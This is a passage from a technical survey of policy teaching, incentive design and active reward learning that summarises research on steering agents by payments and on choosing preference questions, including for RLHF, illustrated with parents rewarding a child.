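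Their teacher changes the environment each time the learner updates its policy. It tries to keep the learner's behaviour close to the target and the altered environment close to the original. It measures both differences together with the Kullback–Leibler rate, which is how far the learner's movements in the altered environment diverge, in the long run, from the target policy's movements in the original one.

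They also tested the method on a four-by-four grid of hills and hollows, where moves uphill often fail. The learner found the shortest route to the goal after four updates without help and three with help. The teacher then led it along the edge of the grid instead, which took four updates. To do so, the teacher in effect lowered two of the centre cells to form a hole that the learner would avoid. The teacher's cost was about 7.2 units, compared with 2.1 for helping the learner along the shortest route. On average, the teacher changed each transition probability by 0.058 at the first update and by 0.036 at the last.

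These tests show that the approach can work, but the teacher had a lot of power. It knew the learner's rewards and algorithm, and it could alter any transition probability. The bicycle comparison also makes the result seem more lasting than it is. A child who has learned to ride wants to keep riding after the training wheels come off, but the learner on the grid still had its old rewards. If the teacher restored the terrain and the learner kept updating its policy, the learner would return to the shortest route.

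### Targets that cover only some states

Many principals don't need to control every action. Parents may care which way their child turns outside school but not what he would do on streets he never walks down. Zhang and colleagues' partial target policies suit such principals.

A partial target can be reachable when the full one is not. If the agent in the four-cell square starts in the upper-left cell and the principal cares only about its route to the goal, what the agent would do in the lower-left cell doesn't matter. A suitable payment in the upper-right cell will lead it across the top. Similarly, parents with a budget of 1.5 can't bring their child home, but if they only want to keep him out of the park and can pay at the library, offering 1.01 there is enough.

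How hard the search becomes depends on the states for which the target prescribes no action. If the agent reaches none of them on the prescribed route, the reward functions worth guessing still form a convex set, for the same reason that a principal can learn from a route without seeing the rest of the policy. If the agent will reach some of them, several behaviours are acceptable, and the set can split into separate pieces.

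Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, prove that letting the designer accept any of several policies can make the problem much harder to compute. Their designer rules out certain actions in certain states and accepts any policy that avoids them. It knows the agent's original rewards and wants to change them as little as possible, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Finding a change whose size is within a factor of √((|S||A|)^(1−p)) of the minimum is NP-hard for any constant p between 0 and 1. The difficulty comes from the number of acceptable policies, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. A designer with one fixed target policy can find an approximate solution efficiently.

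The problem is easy again if the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. In each state, it picks the permitted action that the agent already likes best, raises that action's reward, and lowers any other rewards that still exceed it. If we treat the running example as a single choice and rule out the park, the designer picks the library. It raises the library's reward from 2 to 2.5 and lowers the park's from 3 to 2.5, plus a small margin so that the agent prefers the library, at a cost of about 0.71. A principal that couldn't lower rewards would have to raise the library's by the full 1. The cost measures only how much the rewards change, not what a principal would end up paying.

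### When the principal must find out whom it is paying

Restrictions on offers also affect how cheaply a principal can steer an agent of unknown type. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) consider a principal that has a finite list of reward functions the agent might have and no limit on spending. At each step, the principal offers payments for actions and pays only for the action the agent takes. It wants to lead every type of agent to a target state with the highest possible probability, and to keep the expected cost low for the most expensive type. The agent is more short-sighted than in the earlier models, because it considers only its immediate reward plus the payment.

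In this model, the principal can easily get the agent to the target by working out a route and, at each step, offering enough to satisfy the most demanding type. Savas and colleagues show that it can compute these payments quickly. Saving money is harder, because a cheaper plan may need early offers that reveal the agent's type.

If the principal can adapt its offers to everything that has happened so far, finding the cheapest plan is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. If the offers in each state must stay the same over time, the problem is NP-complete, which most researchers believe is easier but still too hard to solve efficiently in every case. It remains NP-complete if the principal is also limited to paying for one action in each state, like a shop that gives a discount only on purchases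 above a certain total.

Being limited to one paid action can be expensive. Suppose two streets lead home and there are two types of child. One type would take the first street for a little over 1 and the second for a little over 3, while the other type has these amounts reversed. Parents who can pay for both streets need to offer only 1.01 on each, and either child will come home by the street he minds less. If they can pay for only one street and can't change the offer later, they need to offer 3.01 to be sure the child takes it.

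The problem becomes easy when one type demands the most in every state and for every action. The principal can then use linear programs to plan as if it faced that type, and it loses nothing in the worst case by not knowing the agent's true type. Savas and colleagues prove this for the unrestricted problem, in which the principal may adapt its offers as it goes. The parents in the example can't plan this way, because which type of child demands more depends on the street.

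## When can the agent simply be asked, and which questions are best?

Asking works best when the agent benefits from being understood. Someone teaching a robot to load a dishwasher has no reason to mislead it and will usually answer questions for free. Here that person is the agent and the robot is the principal, although most papers on the subject call the robot the agent. The person's patience is limited, so the main problem is choosing the next question well.

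The principal can ask what the agent would do in a certain state, how much it values that state, which of two courses of action it prefers, or which of several simple reward functions is closest to what it wants. Most of these methods are Bayesian. The principal starts with a probability for each possible reward function R and updates it after every answer:

P(R | D, answer) ∝ P(answer | R) · P(R | D),

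where D stands for the earlier answers. The principal usually assumes that the agent answers like a softmax agent, so one surprising answer doesn't rule anything out.

### Asking where the best action is uncertain

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for asking what the agent would do. The principal draws many reward functions from its current belief and works out the agent's policy under each one. It divides the range of probabilities from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. For each state s and action a, it then finds μₛₐ(k), the share of those policies in which the probability of taking a in s falls in interval k. It asks about the state with the highest mean entropy:

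H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) · Σ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k), with the sum running over all actions a and intervals k.

Suppose the parents think four reward functions are equally likely for their child. Under all four, he would go from the start to the park. At the corner, he would go to the library under two of them and home under the other two. The entropy of his action is 0 at the start and 1 bit at the corner, so the parents should ask what he would do at the corner, which he never reaches on his own.

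The rule measures disagreement between policies, not how unpredictable the answer is. If all four reward functions made the child equally likely to turn either way, the parents couldn't predict his answer, but the entropy would be 0 and they would have no reason to ask. Uncertainty about the reward also doesn't count if it doesn't affect the action. Lopes and colleagues give the example of a state with only one available action, where the answer is certain no matter how little the principal knows about the reward.

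Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a method with a bound on the number of questions. The principal has a list of N reward functions, one of which is correct. It usually asks about the state with the lowest value of

W(s) = max over a of Σ p(R) · h_R(s, a), with the sum running over the list.

Here p(R) is the current probability of R, and h_R(s, a) is 1 if action a is optimal in state s under R and −1 if it is not. W is 1 when the same action is optimal under every reward function on the list, and it falls as the leading action becomes less likely to be optimal. In the example, W is 1 at the start and 0 at the corner.

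After t answers, the probability that the principal's best guess is wrong is at most N(1 − λ)ᵗ. To keep this below p, the principal needs at most about

(1/λ) · log(N/p) questions, where λ = u · min{(1 − c)/2, 1/4}.

The number c is closer to 0 when the possible questions split the list more evenly, and u depends on how reliable the answers are. If there are two actions, the agent errs with probability e and the principal assumes an error rate of ê, then

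u = 1 − (1 − e) · ê/(1 − ê) − e · (1 − ê)/ê.

If the agent errs 10% of the time, the principal gets the best bound by assuming 25%, which makes u equal to 0.4. With 500 reward functions, fairly even splits and a 5% allowed chance of failure, about 92 questions are enough. Doubling the number of reward functions adds only 7 questions. If the principal assumes the correct error rate of 10%, u is 0 and there is no bound. Melo and Lopes used the correct rate in their experiments, so their bound does not apply to those runs, but they prove separately that the method still finds the right reward function eventually.

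The bound also depends on which reward functions are on the list. Two groups of states are neighbours if at most one of these functions prescribes different actions in them, and a chain of neighbours must connect every pair of groups. This condition fails if the list covers every possible policy. An answer about one state then reveals nothing about the others, so the principal has to ask about all of them. Melo and Lopes conclude that choosing the questions carefully would hardly help in this case.

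In tests on random problems with 10 states and 5 or 10 actions, the new method predicted the right actions slightly more often than two earlier rules, but the resulting policies earned about the same reward. These tests used lists of 500 reward functions that always included the correct one. One earlier rule, which estimates the gain from every possible answer to every question, took many times as long to compute. In problems with 50 or 100 states, the new method handled larger numbers of actions better than the other earlier rule, which is based on entropy.

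### Measuring what an answer would teach

These rules apply to questions about actions. Expected information gain applies to any question with a known answer model. It is the amount by which the principal expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about R:

I(answer; R | D) = H(answer | D) − E[H(answer | R)],

where H is entropy and E averages over the principal's belief about R. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the principal knew R. Only the difference between them comes from ignorance about the reward.

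If a child is equally likely to be one of two types, and his answer to a question identifies his type correctly 90% of the time, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the parents ask him to choose between two identical routes, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, even though his answer is just as unpredictable. A rule that used only the first term would rate this pointless question as highly as one that was certain to reveal his type.

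Bıyık (2025), in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports that choosing comparisons by information gain made his group's methods about ten times as data-efficient as the baselines of the time. One baseline chose the question expected to remove the most volume from the set of possible reward functions. The information-gain formula also gave a rule for when to stop asking, and it allowed people to answer that two options were "about the same".

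Researchers have since extended the approach to other kinds of evidence. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses information gain to request whole demonstrations instead of single actions, and argues that an earlier heuristic for such requests can prevent learning altogether. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), a principal chooses between sources of evidence, such as demonstrations by different experts in different environments. The principal picks the source with the largest worst-case gain, much as Amin and Singh's greedy rule picks environments.

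### A question that teaches a lot but changes nothing

Learning a lot about the reward doesn't always help the principal decide what to do. Suppose the parents want to choose whichever of two outings their child would like best. Both stop at a playground, then one goes to the park and the other to the library. The library is worth 2 to him. The park is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, and the playground is equally likely to be worth 0, 2, 4 or 6. He can tell them exactly what any place is worth to him.

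| Question | Information about his rewards | Expected improvement in the outing |
|---|---|---|
| What is the playground worth? | 2 bits | 0 |
| What is the park worth? | 1 bit | 0.5 |

The playground question is the most informative, but the child will go to the playground either way. If the parents ask about the park instead, they can choose the park when it is worth 3 and the library otherwise. The second stop is then worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2 if they don't ask.

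Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a rule that avoids this waste. Write G(π) for the total reward that the principal believes policy π would earn. In each round, the principal takes two steps:

1. From a set of policies that might be optimal, it picks the pair π₁ and π₂ with the greatest uncertainty about G(π₁) − G(π₂).
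2. It asks the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about that difference.

Anything that both policies collect cancels out of the difference. In the example, the playground question gives no information about which trip is better, and the park question gives 1 bit. To find policies that might be optimal, the principal draws reward functions at random from its belief and computes the best policy for each. This avoids questions that compare two clearly bad policies.

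Lindner and colleagues tested the rule with simulated answers. In one task, a simulated swimming or four-legged robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The principal could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. The table gives the average regret, which is how much less reward the final policy earned than one trained on the true reward function.

| How the principal chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
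|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Best expected improvement on the highest rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Lindner and colleagues' rule | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same rule, with the candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions to gain the most information about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. The new rule led to much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. It also took about 40 hours per run, compared with 2 to 3 for the baselines. Computing the candidate policies only once reduced this to 10 or 20 hours but lost much of the advantage.

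The results were less consistent elsewhere. In a driving simulator, the new rule was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On eight standard robot-control tasks, with a neural network as the reward model and 1,400 comparisons, the rule learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few tasks. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward function learned this way for one environment may not suit another. For example, the parents would wish they had asked about the playground if they could skip it next week.

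### Asking which reward function to use

Questions about proxy reward functions can prepare the principal for new environments. A proxy is a simple reward function that a designer writes to approximate what they want. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up a program to buy flights. She cares about price, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward function until it picks the right flight from the training examples. The program never picks an overnight flight in those examples, so she forgets to penalise them, and later it buys one.

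Mindermann and colleagues replace this process with a series of small choices. The program offers Alice a few proxy reward functions and asks which is best. It assumes that she picks proxy w with probability proportional to

exp(β · E[R(ξ)]),

where ξ is the behaviour that w would produce in the training environment, R is what she really wants, and a larger β means she makes fewer mistakes. The program can offer two proxies that both ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, and the program learns that she dislikes overnight flights, even though neither flight was her favourite.

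Asking about small sets of options works because it forces the agent to compare outcomes it would normally reject. If a perfectly rational agent chooses from all the proxies at once, the principal learns only which is best. By asking about two at a time, the principal can learn the whole ranking. With five proxies, there are 120 possible rankings but only 5 possible answers to which is best.

The principal can choose the set of options by information gain, but comparing every possible set is too slow. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 proxies from 100. Mindermann and colleagues instead add one proxy at a time, always the one that increases information gain most, which takes about 500 calculations. In their tests, this did as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

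They simulated the flight problem with 100 flights and 20 features, and a navigation problem on a 10-by-10 grid. Each principal asked 20 questions and then planned in 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, offering small sets of options led to better plans than repeatedly offering every proxy. Choosing questions by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random, especially towards the end, when little uncertainty remained and a random question was unlikely to reduce it.

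In another kind of question, the designer set the weight of one feature while the principal fixed the others. These questions also worked when the true reward depended on combinations of features and the proxies did not. But if the principal wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of features, it became confident in its answer and still planned badly. Falling uncertainty alone therefore does not show that the questions are working.

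Mindermann and colleagues tested their questions on a simulated designer, not on people. The designer made mistakes at exactly the rate the principal assumed, and was no more likely to make them when choosing from a larger set.

### Learning the reward only as far as it matters

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the principal specify which differences between reward functions matter to it. It does this with a score f(R₁, R₂), which is higher when the two reward functions are more alike for its purposes. The principal then asks the question that maximises

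E over answers of E[f(R₁, R₂) | D, answer],

where R₁ and R₂ are two independent draws from its updated belief. It looks for answers after which the remaining reward functions would mostly agree.

For the outing, f could be 0 if both reward functions favour the same trip and −1 if they don't. Two randomly drawn reward functions disagree half the time, so the score starts at −0.5. The playground question leaves the score at −0.5, and the park question raises it to 0. If the parents later expect to choose whether to stop at the playground, they can include that decision in f. Ordinary information gain is a special case in which f depends on the probability of each exact reward function.

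Ellis and colleagues compared three versions of f with ordinary information gain. One version measured whether two reward functions predicted the same answers, another whether they ranked behaviours alike, and the third was EPIC distance, which disregards shaping. In each test, the principal asked its questions in one setting and used what it learned in another:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
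- The principal learned where a robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, then applied this to a different model of arm.
- It learned what counts as good writing from Reddit comments about veterinary questions, then judged comments about philosophy.

The new rules beat ordinary information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85%. The version of f designed for a particular measure usually did best on that measure, but in the Reddit writing task, the version based on predicting answers eventually did best on both measures tested. The answers were again simulated, with about 95% matching the true reward function, and even "good writing" was defined by a random weighting of features such as sentiment and reading level. The results support choosing questions with the final use in mind, but they don't show how well people can answer those questions.

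An earlier rule, maximum regret, also focuses on decisions. The principal looks for two likely reward functions where the best behaviour for each does badly under the other, then asks the agent to choose between those two behaviours. Ellis and colleagues note that this finds the best behaviour faster than ordinary information gain, but the principal must be able to compute the best behaviour for any reward function, which is often too slow.

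### When choosing one question at a time is nearly optimal

All these rules are greedy, because the principal picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. Ellis and colleagues point to two conditions under which a greedy principal achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the improvement that the best possible plan could achieve with the same number of questions. Each answer must be expected to help or at least do no harm, and a question must never become more valuable after other answers have come in, a property called adaptive submodularity. The guarantee for Amin and Singh's greedy choice of environments relied on a similar property.

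The second condition can easily fail when questions are valued by how much they improve decisions. Suppose one trip is worth 3 to the child, and another has two stops that are each equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. The second trip is worth 2 on average, so the parents choose the first. If they ask about one stop and learn that it is worth 2, the second trip's average rises only to 3, which is no better than the first, so neither question has any value by itself. But if they ask about both stops, there is a one-in-four chance of learning that the second trip is worth 4, which is 1 more than the first, so the two questions together are worth 0.25. A greedy principal that valued each question only by how much it improved the decision would stop before asking either.

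Under Lindner and colleagues' rule, the questions would continue in this case, because each answer gives half a bit of information about the difference between the trips. This is a practical reason to measure an answer's information about a decision instead of its immediate benefit, but it is not a general guarantee. Ellis and colleagues say that the usual rules for choosing questions about rewards do not satisfy adaptive submodularity, and that no guarantee is known for ordinary information gain. Their 63% result applies only to scores that meet both conditions.

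*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the principal can't run out of useful questions while its policy is still doubtful. If the policy still has a significant chance of making a poor choice somewhere, then a demonstration in some state has at least a minimum expected gain in information about whether the policy is good enough.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

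Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has made comparison questions a standard part of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model. Comparisons are expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to choose more informative pairs.

A large neural network doesn't normally provide the probabilities that these rules need. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) leaves a pretrained language model unchanged and trains several small networks on top of it to predict the reward. The average of their predictions is the estimate, and the spread measures the uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead updates a belief about the reward model after each answer. On standard robot-control data,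 this method needed fewer comparisons and less computing time than other Bayesian methods for neural networks.

Developers also have to decide whether to ask about the best responses or the most uncertain ones. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) mixes the two approaches in adjustable proportions. One compares strong responses with each other, which helps the principal find the best one, and the other picks pairs whose winner is hardest to predict.

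Earlier theoretical work borrowed rules from experimental design, the branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take. Those rules mainly limit the number of comparisons in the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, and describes it as the first such bound for this task.

It is less clear that choosing comparisons carefully improves the finished language model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper suggests that modern models have strong prior knowledge and produce so many useful pairs of responses that a random choice is good enough. It tested only one selection rule, on models with up to 7 billion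 parameters, and leaves open whether the result holds for much larger models. Because random selection takes almost no work, a developer should still require a more complicated rule to beat it clearly.

For robots, helping people answer a question may be as important as choosing it. People can't pay attention to everything while they teach, so the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) identifies the features their teaching covered poorly and asks about those. It also explains what each question is about, so that the person knows what to look for. In simulations with few questions, targeting the neglected features improved results by up to 30.8% over standard methods. In a study with real users, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together.

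### Asking or paying

A single comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most 1 bit, much less than a round of incentives can. By the earlier counting argument, finding 16 rewards to the precision used in the simulated walk home would take at least 174 comparisons, while 5 rounds might be enough if the principal saw the whole policy each time. But someone may answer a comparison in a minute, whereas a round of incentives can take a day. The principal can also ask about situations it would be unable or unwilling to create.

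Questions take up the agent's time, some less than others. Bıyık points out that choosing between two robot behaviours is often easier than demonstrating the right one, but the person usually has to watch both. When people watched only one behaviour and described what to change in their own words, learning was almost twice as fast. Incentives can be less disruptive to an agent going about its usual activities, though it may also find constant offers intrusive.

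Comparisons also partly answer Zhang and Parkes's objection that people can't put a value on a single state or think through every policy. A child who can do neither may still know which of two afternoons he enjoyed more. Comparisons don't help when the options differ in many ways or when he is unaware of what drives his choices. The principal can accept "about the same" as an answer or change only one feature at a time. However, most evidence for the selection rules comes from simulated agents, which don't get tired or confused.

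Comparing the park with home doesn't tell the parents how much they would have to pay, but they can ask, "Would you come home for 2.5?" An honest answer gives them the same inequality as a real offer, at no cost.

But the child has a reason to lie. His true minimum is just over 2, but if he claims to need 3.9, his parents may pay him almost twice as much as necessary. He loses nothing at the moment he lies. If he turned down a real offer of 2.5 in the hope of more, he would lose 0.5 that day, so offers discourage lying but don't prevent it.

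Economists have a way to combine the two. The parents ask the child for the lowest payment he would accept, then draw a payment at random between 0 and 4. If the payment is at least as high as his answer, he comes home and receives it. Otherwise he goes to the park. He can't raise the payment by exaggerating, and if his true minimum is 2 but he says 3, he misses any payment between 2 and 3, which he would have gladly accepted. His best answer is therefore the truth, as long as he believes his answer won't affect later offers.

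Even a self-interested answer can be useful. If the child says he needs 3, he has no reason to understate the amount, so his parents can treat 3 as an upper limit and search below it with real offers.

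## What if the agent errs, is still learning or misleads on purpose?

A child who would come home for 2 may turn down 2.5 because he wants a better offer, wasn't paying attention, or hasn't yet found out what he likes. His parents see the same refusal in each case, and the methods described so far would lead them to the same false conclusion.

### What one mistake does

The loop of guesses and offers treats every response as proof. If the child is distracted when his parents offer 2.5 and goes to the park, the loop permanently removes the true gap of 2 from the consistent set.

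The parents may not notice that anything is wrong. They next offer 3.25, and he comes home. If they then look for a cheaper offer, they try only amounts between 2.5 and 3.25. He accepts them all, as he would accept anything over 2. His later behaviour is therefore consistent with the false limit, and they go on overpaying by about 0.5 a day.

A mistaken acceptance is easier to spot. If he comes home for 1.5 because he forgot that the offer was that low, the parents think they have succeeded, but the next day he goes to the park despite the same offer. When he also turns down 1.6, no reward function fits all his responses. The parents then know that one of their assumptions is false, though not which one. The worst mistake is turning down the largest offer the budget allows, because the parents then conclude that no incentive will work and stop trying.

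Longer searches are more likely to include a mistake. If one response in a hundred is wrong, a search of ten rounds has about a 10% chance of including at least one wrong response. The chance rises to about 93% for a search of 263 rounds, the centroid limit in the simulated walk home.

Zhang and Parkes expect no major problems from an agent that can "almost plan". Their safety margin supports this if the agent's mistakes are small. Suppose the child never makes a choice that is more than 0.1 worse for him than his best option. An offer that makes home better than the park by more than 0.1 will still bring him home, and if he refuses 2.5, his parents can safely conclude that the gap is at least 2.4. But they can never narrow the gap to a range of less than 0.2. In a longer problem, small losses add up. If each choice can be up to η worse for the agent than the best one, the principal has to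 relax the IRL constraints by as much as η/(1 − γ).

### Three repairs

For larger mistakes, the principal can look for the reward function that breaks the inequalities least, rather than one that satisfies them all. Suppose the child turns down 1.5, turns down 2.5 by mistake, accepts 2.25 on two days and accepts 3. No gap fits all five responses. A gap of 2.25 comes closest, because it conflicts only with the refusal of 2.5, by 0.25. This estimate is still too high, but more acceptances at lower offers would bring it down.

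*When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) similarly estimates rewards with a linear program that minimises slack variables, which measure the amount by which each inequality fails. This repair works only if the principal sometimes tests its conclusions. If the parents in the earlier example never went below 2.5 again, they would have no reason to revise the false limit.

The parents can also repeat each offer and go by the majority of the responses. If the child errs one time in ten, a search with four offers has a 34% chance of including an error. Making each offer three times lowers the chance of a wrong majority anywhere in the search to 11%, but takes 12 rounds. For a search of 263 offers, the parents would have to make each one 13 times to keep that chance below 5%, for a total of about 3,400 rounds.

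A likelihood model can need far fewer rounds than repeating every offer 13 times, because the principal can move on as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the principal knows the error rate is 10%, a refusal of 2.5 makes every gap above 2.5 nine times as likely as before, relative to every gap below it. Two acceptances of the same offer then shift the odds to nine to one the other way. No reward function drops out completely, so the principal can recover from a mistake. Each yes-or-no response gives at most 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the search takes at least 1.9 times as many rounds as with a child who never errs.

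These calculations assume that mistakes are equally common at every offer, but a softmax agent makes most of its mistakes when two options are close in value. With a noise level of 1 and only the park and home to choose from, the majority response to an offer of 3 is right with 95% probability after 11 days. For an offer of 2.25, reaching the same probability takes about 170 days. Repeating an offer doesn't help if the child makes the same mistake every time.

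### Mistakes that follow a pattern

People make many mistakes of that kind. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how such biases affect IRL. They started from the calculation that a perfect planner repeats until the values settle:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

They then changed one part of it at a time.

| Part of the calculation | Change | Resulting bias |
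|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Random errors |
| Transition probabilities | Raise each one to the power n and rescale | Too much or too little belief in one's own control |
| Transition probabilities | Shift them towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Use logarithms and give losses a different weight | Loss aversion and insensitivity to large amounts |
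| Adding up rewards | Count mainly the best moment | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| Discounting | Discount more heavily, look only a few steps ahead or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

For example, suppose an action has an 80% chance of getting the child to the park and otherwise takes him to the library. With n = 2, he plans as if the chance were 94%.

A bias can make an agent's rewards easier to infer if the principal knows about it. Suppose a child can go to the park, which is worth 3 every period, or to a sweet shop, which is worth either 1 or 5 for one period and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.5, the shop's value from the start is 0.5 or 2.5, so a perfect planner goes to the park either way. A child who looks only one step ahead compares 3 with 1 or 5, and goes to the shop only if it is worth 5. Parents who know that he is short-sighted can therefore learn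 the shop's value by watching him once.

Chan and colleagues tested this on 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Three unknown rewards could each take four values, which made 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the principal used the correct model of that person's bias to work out the probability of each reward function. Every bias except the altered rewards had at least one strength at which the principal learned more from the biased person than from a perfect planner. The advantage grew as the runs got longer. At 30 steps, a certain degree of optimism helped most. Many other bias settings, especially extreme ones, made the rewards harder to infer.

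Chan and colleagues also prove that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational behaviour reveals as much as any behaviour could. In their example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she cares much about speed, while a short-sighted driver who wants to go fast starts to pass on the right.

A principal with the wrong model will misread the same behaviour. Parents who think their child plans perfectly will conclude, when they see him at the shop, that it is worth at least 6 to him, because only then would one visit make up for giving up the park. If they start raising a payment at the park, he switches once it passes 2 per period. The payment works, but they conclude that the shop is worth 10 when it is really worth 5. If the park then changed so that he could enjoy it for only one period too, they would expect to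 have to pay 7, although a little over 2 would still be enough. So a wrong model may be good enough for steering the agent in one fixed environment, but it may not be good enough for predicting behaviour elsewhere.

In tests by Chan and colleagues on simulated people, treating a systematically biased person as someone who makes only random errors could be worse than keeping the initial beliefs. A principal that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one that assumed random errors. The researchers simulated people because they had no independent way to find out a real person's reward function and check the inferences against it.

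The advantage of learning from a biased agent should also be smaller for a principal that can make offers. In the shop example, offering a perfect planner 1.5 to visit the shop would reveal the shop's value as quickly as watching the short-sighted child. The planner would go to the shop if the shop was worth 5 and to the park if the shop was worth 1.

### An agent that is still learning

All these models of error assume that the agent's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* criticises this assumption, which fails when the agent is still finding out what it likes. Zhang and Parkes left learning agents to future work, and asked whether the extra rewards that designers use to speed up a machine's learning could be adapted to an agent whose rewards the designers don't know.

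Suppose the child has been to the library once, on a dull day when it was worth only 0.5, although it is worth 2 on average. His parents offer him an extra 1.5 for going to the library. He expects a total of 2 there and 3 at the park, so he turns them down, and they wrongly conclude that he prefers the park by at least 1.5, when the true gap is 1. Repeating the offer doesn't help, because he learns nothing new about the library while he keeps going to the park.

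A larger offer would let him find out. If they pay 2.6, he goes, and after three ordinary visits his average for the library rises to about 1.63. An offer of 1.4 would then be enough, and after nine ordinary visits, an offer just over 1.15 would be. If the library were really worth 3.5 on an ordinary day, he would keep going without payment after six more visits. The parents should therefore give old refusals less weight and be ready to lower their offers.

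Dogan and colleagues study this problem in a version of their earlier model, with a single choice in each round and a payment on every action. Like the principal, the agent now has to learn its own average rewards from random samples. The principal still sees only the agent's choices. It again explores in some rounds and uses its current estimates in the others.

They prove that the principal's regret, measured against a principal that knows every average reward, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The result holds for any learning method that limits how often the agent fails to choose what is truly best for it, given the payments. Dogan and colleagues prove that an agent meets this condition if it usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes tries a random one. A child who never tries anything that looks worse might not meet it, because after one dull visit he could turn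 down an offer of 1.5 forever.

The guarantee may also take a very long time to become useful. Even at the earlier rate of T^(11/12), which applies to an agent that knows its own rewards and only sometimes acts arbitrarily, halving the average regret per round takes 4,096 times as many rounds.

Dogan and colleagues simulate energy contracts in which a utility company pays an aggregator, a firm that pools power stored in electric cars and home batteries, to reserve capacity for the grid. Both companies' profits vary with demand, market prices and the supply of renewable energy. The authors report that the simulations support their theory, but their agent doesn't know the principal's model or try to learn it. A real aggregator that signs a new contract every hour could work out how its choices affect the next fee.

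### Holding out for a better offer

A child who understands how his parents set their offers can profit from seeming reluctant. Suppose they offer 2.5, and he expects them to raise it to 4 permanently if he refuses. Coming home today is worth 3.5 to him and going to the park is worth 3, so he loses 0.5 today by going to the park, but from tomorrow he gets 5 a day instead of 3.5.

Let q be the weight he gives to tomorrow's trip compared with today's, with q² for the day after and so on. This is separate from γ, which applies to the periods within one trip. The higher offer is worth an extra 1.5 · (q + q² + …) = 1.5q/(1 − q) to him, so he gains by refusing whenever q is above 0.25, which is true even of a fairly impatient child.

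The fastest search can be the easiest for an agent to exploit. If the parents think the gap is between 0 and 4, binary search starts with an offer of about 2.01. He gives up only 0.01 by refusing, and the next offer is about 3. If he accepts and they keep searching for the smallest offer he will take, they will offer less next time. Economists call this penalty for cooperating the ratchet effect. Zhang and Parkes's procedure avoids this part of the problem by stopping as soon as the agent follows the target policy.

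Raising the offer slowly also helps. Suppose the parents start at 2.1 and add 0.1 after each refusal, up to a limit of 4. If the child refuses an offer of x, he gives up x − 2 today and gains 0.1 a day from tomorrow. With q = 0.5, he accepts 2.1 at once. With q = 0.9, he holds out until 2.9, and with q = 0.99, he waits for the full 4. An impatient child therefore accepts a small offer, but a patient one can still hold out for the parents' limit.

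### Why patience can also help the principal

Zhang and Parkes do not deal with strategic agents in their value-based paper. In a footnote to their other 2008 paper, they claim that a simple rule can still teach such an agent the target policy if the agent is patient enough and the target is attainable with the available incentives. In 2009, Zhang and colleagues gave a game-theoretic interpretation of their methods for strategic agents in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*. In their general paper on environment design, they state two more conditions. The principal must care only about whether the agent follows the target, and the agent must prefer any change the principal makes to no change.

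The idea is that an agent that likes receiving offers won't want the principal to give up. Each response that misses the target rules out more reward functions, so the agent can hold out for only a limited number of rounds before the principal has none left to try. A patient agent will change its behaviour before that happens.

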